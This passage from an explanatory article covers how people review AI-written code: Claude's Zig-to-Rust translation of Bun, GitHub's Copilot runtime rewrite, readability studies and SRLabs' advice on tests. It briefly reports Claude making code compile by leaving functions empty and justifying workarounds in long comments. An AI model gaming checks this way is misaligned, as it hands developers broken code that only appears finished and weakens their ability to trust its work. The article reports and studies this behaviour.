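Sumner therefore relied mostly on other checks. Bun's tests were written in a different language, TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on the new code. They make more than a million checks, and Sumner merged the Rust version only after every test had passed on every platform.

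Two more copies of Claude reviewed each piece of code. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and were told to assume the change was wrong. In one case they caught code that compiled and looked plausible but would have freed the same memory twice.

Sumner also read some of the code. He read through the guide with Claude's instructions for translating each Zig pattern, and tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. Later he compared a lot of the Rust with the original Zig, and checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions.

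Sumner usually responded to a problem by changing the instructions. At one stage Claude got code to compile by leaving functions empty, and wrote long comments to justify its workarounds. He told the AI reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph-long comment, and the problem stopped within hours.

### What the checks missed

By July, Sumner knew of 19 things the translation had broken, and the team had fixed them all. Most broke because code that looks the same in Zig and Rust can behave differently. For example, Bun's Zig code added a file to a list inside an `assert`, an instruction that checks whether something is true. Zig always runs whatever is inside an `assert`. Rust's `debug_assert!` looks similar, but the compiler leaves it and everything inside it out of the version that users get, so that version of Bun stopped adding the file.

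Sumner had asked for a nearly literal translation so that anyone who understood the Zig would understand the Rust. This made the code easier to compare, but its familiarity could also lead a reader to overlook a mistake like this one, much as a misleading name can.

Another mistake had a comment next to it. Bun stores long filenames in blocks, and the original code made room for 2,048 in each. The translation made room for only 64, and the comment clearly described this number as a stand-in until a later phase. Nobody acted on the comment in time, so the maximum fell from 8.4 million filenames to 270,272, and some real projects hit the new limit.

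Rust makes some risky code easier to find. Programmers have to mark code with the word `unsafe` if it uses operations that the compiler can't check for memory errors. In July about 27,000 of Bun's 780,000 lines of Rust were in blocks marked this way, so a reviewer looking for memory errors knows where to start. Zig has no equivalent label.

Lockwood (2026) was more sceptical in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* By 27 July, Bun had gone 11 weeks without a new release, and its bot had 2,475 proposed changes open, up from 1,277 on 9 July, an increase of about 67 a day. This suggests that agents were proposing changes much faster than the project could decide on them. It doesn't show that unread code was reaching users, since these were only proposals and some may have been duplicates.

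### GitHub's more gradual rewrite

GitHub replaced the software that runs its Copilot coding agent with more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14 and a half weeks. Toub says a rewrite this size "wasn't affordable before agents" (*Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot*, 2026). It cost about $120,000 in AI usage and took three weeks of Toub's time, according to Engineer's Codex (*The Codebase Rewrite is Back*, 2026).

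The team replaced one component at a time and published 135 releases along the way, so it could look for problems in each new part before replacing the next. InfoQ's *Github Migrates Copilot Runtime to Rust with AI-Assisted Rewrite* (2026) reports 128 pull requests, which are changes proposed for review. Toub's teammates reviewed the work, but Jovanović's *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (2026) has a section headed "No Human Read All 800,000 Lines of Rust". If those pull requests contained all the new code, they averaged 6,250 lines each. At 400 lines an hour, a pull request of that size would take about two working days to read.

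Danjou used AI to translate a much smaller program from Python into Rust, a language he can't write. He split the work into changes of a few hundred lines so that a reviewer could read each one in one sitting. The AI could have generated all the code in a few days, but the project took about three weeks. Danjou trusted the result because he could run the old and new programs side by side and compare them.

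Rewrites are unusually easy to check by comparing the two programs, because the old one defines what the new one should do. Engineer's Codex warns that agents still miss hidden behaviour in the old system. A more basic problem for security is that the old program may be wrong. Claude copied at least one mistake from Bun's Zig code into the Rust version, and comparing two programs can't reveal a mistake they share.

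### Is AI-written code hard to read?

New features have no old version to compare against, so reviewers depend more on the code itself. Studies so far suggest that short pieces of AI-written code are about as readable as human-written ones.

*Code Readability in the Age of Large Language Models* (Takerngsaksiri, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 118 software practitioners in June 2024. 65% spent more than half their working time reading code, and 81% thought readability was important. 39% said AI-written code was more readable than human-written code, 27% said it was less readable, and 34% saw little difference.

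The team also gave 144 tasks that Atlassian's engineers had already completed to the software company's coding agent, which used GPT-4 at the time. They compared the agent's code with the engineers' across 250 files, using eight automatic measures such as length, the share of comments and the number of possible paths through the code. The agent's files tended to be slightly longer. In a random pair of one AI-written and one human-written file, the AI's would be longer about six times in ten. The number of paths was almost the same.

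These measures miss much of what a security reviewer needs. `f3` is shorter than `download_invoice` and uses fewer names, so several of the measures would rate it easier to read. Atlassian, which sells the agent, says in its own summary of the study that such agents can produce code that teams can "trust and maintain". The measures can't support the claim about trust, because a short, simple function can still give unauthorized users access.

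*Characterizing Readability Issue Patterns and the Role of Prompt Design* (Ye, Ran and colleagues, 2026) tested five newer models on 2,735 Python tasks. It used a formula to compare the readability of the models' code with that of code people had published before 2022. On average, the models' code scored higher 57.5% of the time on tasks from real projects and 51.2% of the time on programming puzzles. Results varied by model. Gemini 3 scored higher than people on 64.7% of the project tasks, while GPT-5 did so on 41.8% of the puzzles.

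The formula matched human experts' labels only about 74% of the time, so Ye and colleagues also read 1,000 pairs of solutions, using the highest-scoring AI answer for each task. When the human's code was harder to read, the usual problems were missing comments and inconsistent style. Problems in the AI's code included unnecessary complexity, comments that just repeated the code, and "unknown API usage" (an API is the set of functions that a library offers).

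Comments that repeat the code can make it look well documented without recording what anyone intended. "Checks permissions and returns the file" is an accurate comment for the flawed `download_invoice`, but unlike the original comment, it wouldn't help anyone notice the flaw.

Ye and colleagues found that prompts could improve readability a little, for example by specifying the style or listing things to avoid. But none of the functions from real projects in the study was longer than 100 lines. Mozilla is worried about whole programs, which can be hard to understand even if every function in them is clear.

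### Review becomes the slow step

Microsoft began testing GitHub's coding agent in May 2025 on the core code of .NET, its platform for building software. According to daily.dev's summary of the first ten months, the agent proposed 878 changes and the team accepted 535. The agent did best at cleaning up and removing code and worst at improving performance. The team found that reviewing code had replaced writing it as the bottleneck.

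About two thirds of the lines the agent added were tests, but an AI-written test can contain the same mistake as the code it checks. For example, an agent might write an access check that wrongly lets every logged-in customer download every invoice, then write a test that passes when this happens. A reviewer therefore has to read the tests as well.

The .NET figures count the changes people accepted but don't measure how many mistakes people missed. SRLabs' *AI-generated code, AI-generated findings, and the verification bottleneck* cites a 2026 Sonar survey that gives some reason for concern. In it, 96% of developers said they didn't fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before adding it to a project.

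AI reviewers can take over some of the work of checking code. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) describes OpenAI's own reviewer. OpenAI expects AI to produce more code than people can thoroughly check. It designed the reviewer to raise few false alarms, even though it would then miss more bugs, because developers ignore a tool that is often wrong. This is a sensible use of people's limited attention, but it makes a review with no comments less reassuring.

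### Does anyone still need to read the code?

*The end of programming* (Dix, 2026) argues that people will soon review what software does rather than its code. Dix, who founded the database company InfluxData, expects that most code "won't have been written or even read by humans". He thinks AI-written software will improve through testing and use, with the AI fixing whatever goes wrong. He had Claude Fable build two database features this way, in 14 and 28 hours, but he had released neither and didn't consider them ready for customers.

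His main example, Bun, partly supports him. Claude Code has run on the Rust version since June, and Sumner says barely anyone noticed. But the translation started with a huge set of existing tests, and an engineer who knew the program well read much of the translated code.

Testing through use is also much weaker for security. Customers will complain if they can't download their own invoices, but they will probably never try to download anyone else's. If the software allows it, the first person to find out may be an attacker.

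SRLabs, a security firm that audits code, thinks people should stay in charge of what the software is meant to allow. It says AI-written code often has no "human-owned explanation of intent", so reviewers have to work out what a change is for before they can judge whether it is safe. Adding an AI reviewer doesn't solve this if it has the same mistaken idea as the model that wrote the code.

For changes that affect permissions or payments, SRLabs recommends writing down the rule that must hold and testing at least one action that the software must refuse. For the invoice company, that test could be:

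```python
def test_other_customers_are_refused():
    with pytest.raises(PermissionDenied):
        download_invoice(other_customer, invoice)
```

`pytest` is a common testing tool for Python. The test passes only if the program blocks another logged-in customer from getting the invoice, so the original `download_invoice` would fail it. The billing manager could check that the test matches the company's policy without reading the function, even if it were a thousand lines long.

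So Dix is probably right that people don't need to read every line, but they do need to read the rules and the tests that enforce them, and those have to be legible. Tests cover only the cases somebody thought of, though. This one doesn't cover a clerk who has moved out of the billing department but kept the old permissions. To find cases like that, a person or an AI has to examine the program for what else it allows.

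SRLabs also wants a reviewer who can explain the change without relying on a tool's output. People need the same understanding to judge AI reports of flaws, as the maintainers of curl and radare2 had to do. A maintainer who can't follow the code has to trust both the report and the fix.

Maintainers may also change code just to make the reports stop. SRLabs describes how a programmer replaced a function in OpenSC, a library for smart cards, partly because automatic checkers kept flagging it. Eli Schwartz, writing on a security mailing list, thought the purpose was to reduce the number of reports, not necessarily to make the software safer. The replacement may have been harmless, but the temptation to make such changes will grow as AI tools produce more findings than people can review.

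An experiment with school mathematics problems suggests that developers could train models to write code that people find easier to check. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) trained models to solve these problems. Rewarding only correct answers could make the solutions harder to follow. When they trained the model to write correct solutions that a smaller model could verify, people with limited time also got better at checking them.

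If code works the same way, training models only to pass tests could make their programs harder to understand, as Mozilla fears. Asking a weaker model to explain a change might then be an easy way to predict whether people could follow it. But the method may not work on a program the size of Bun, which is far longer than a school mathematics problem.
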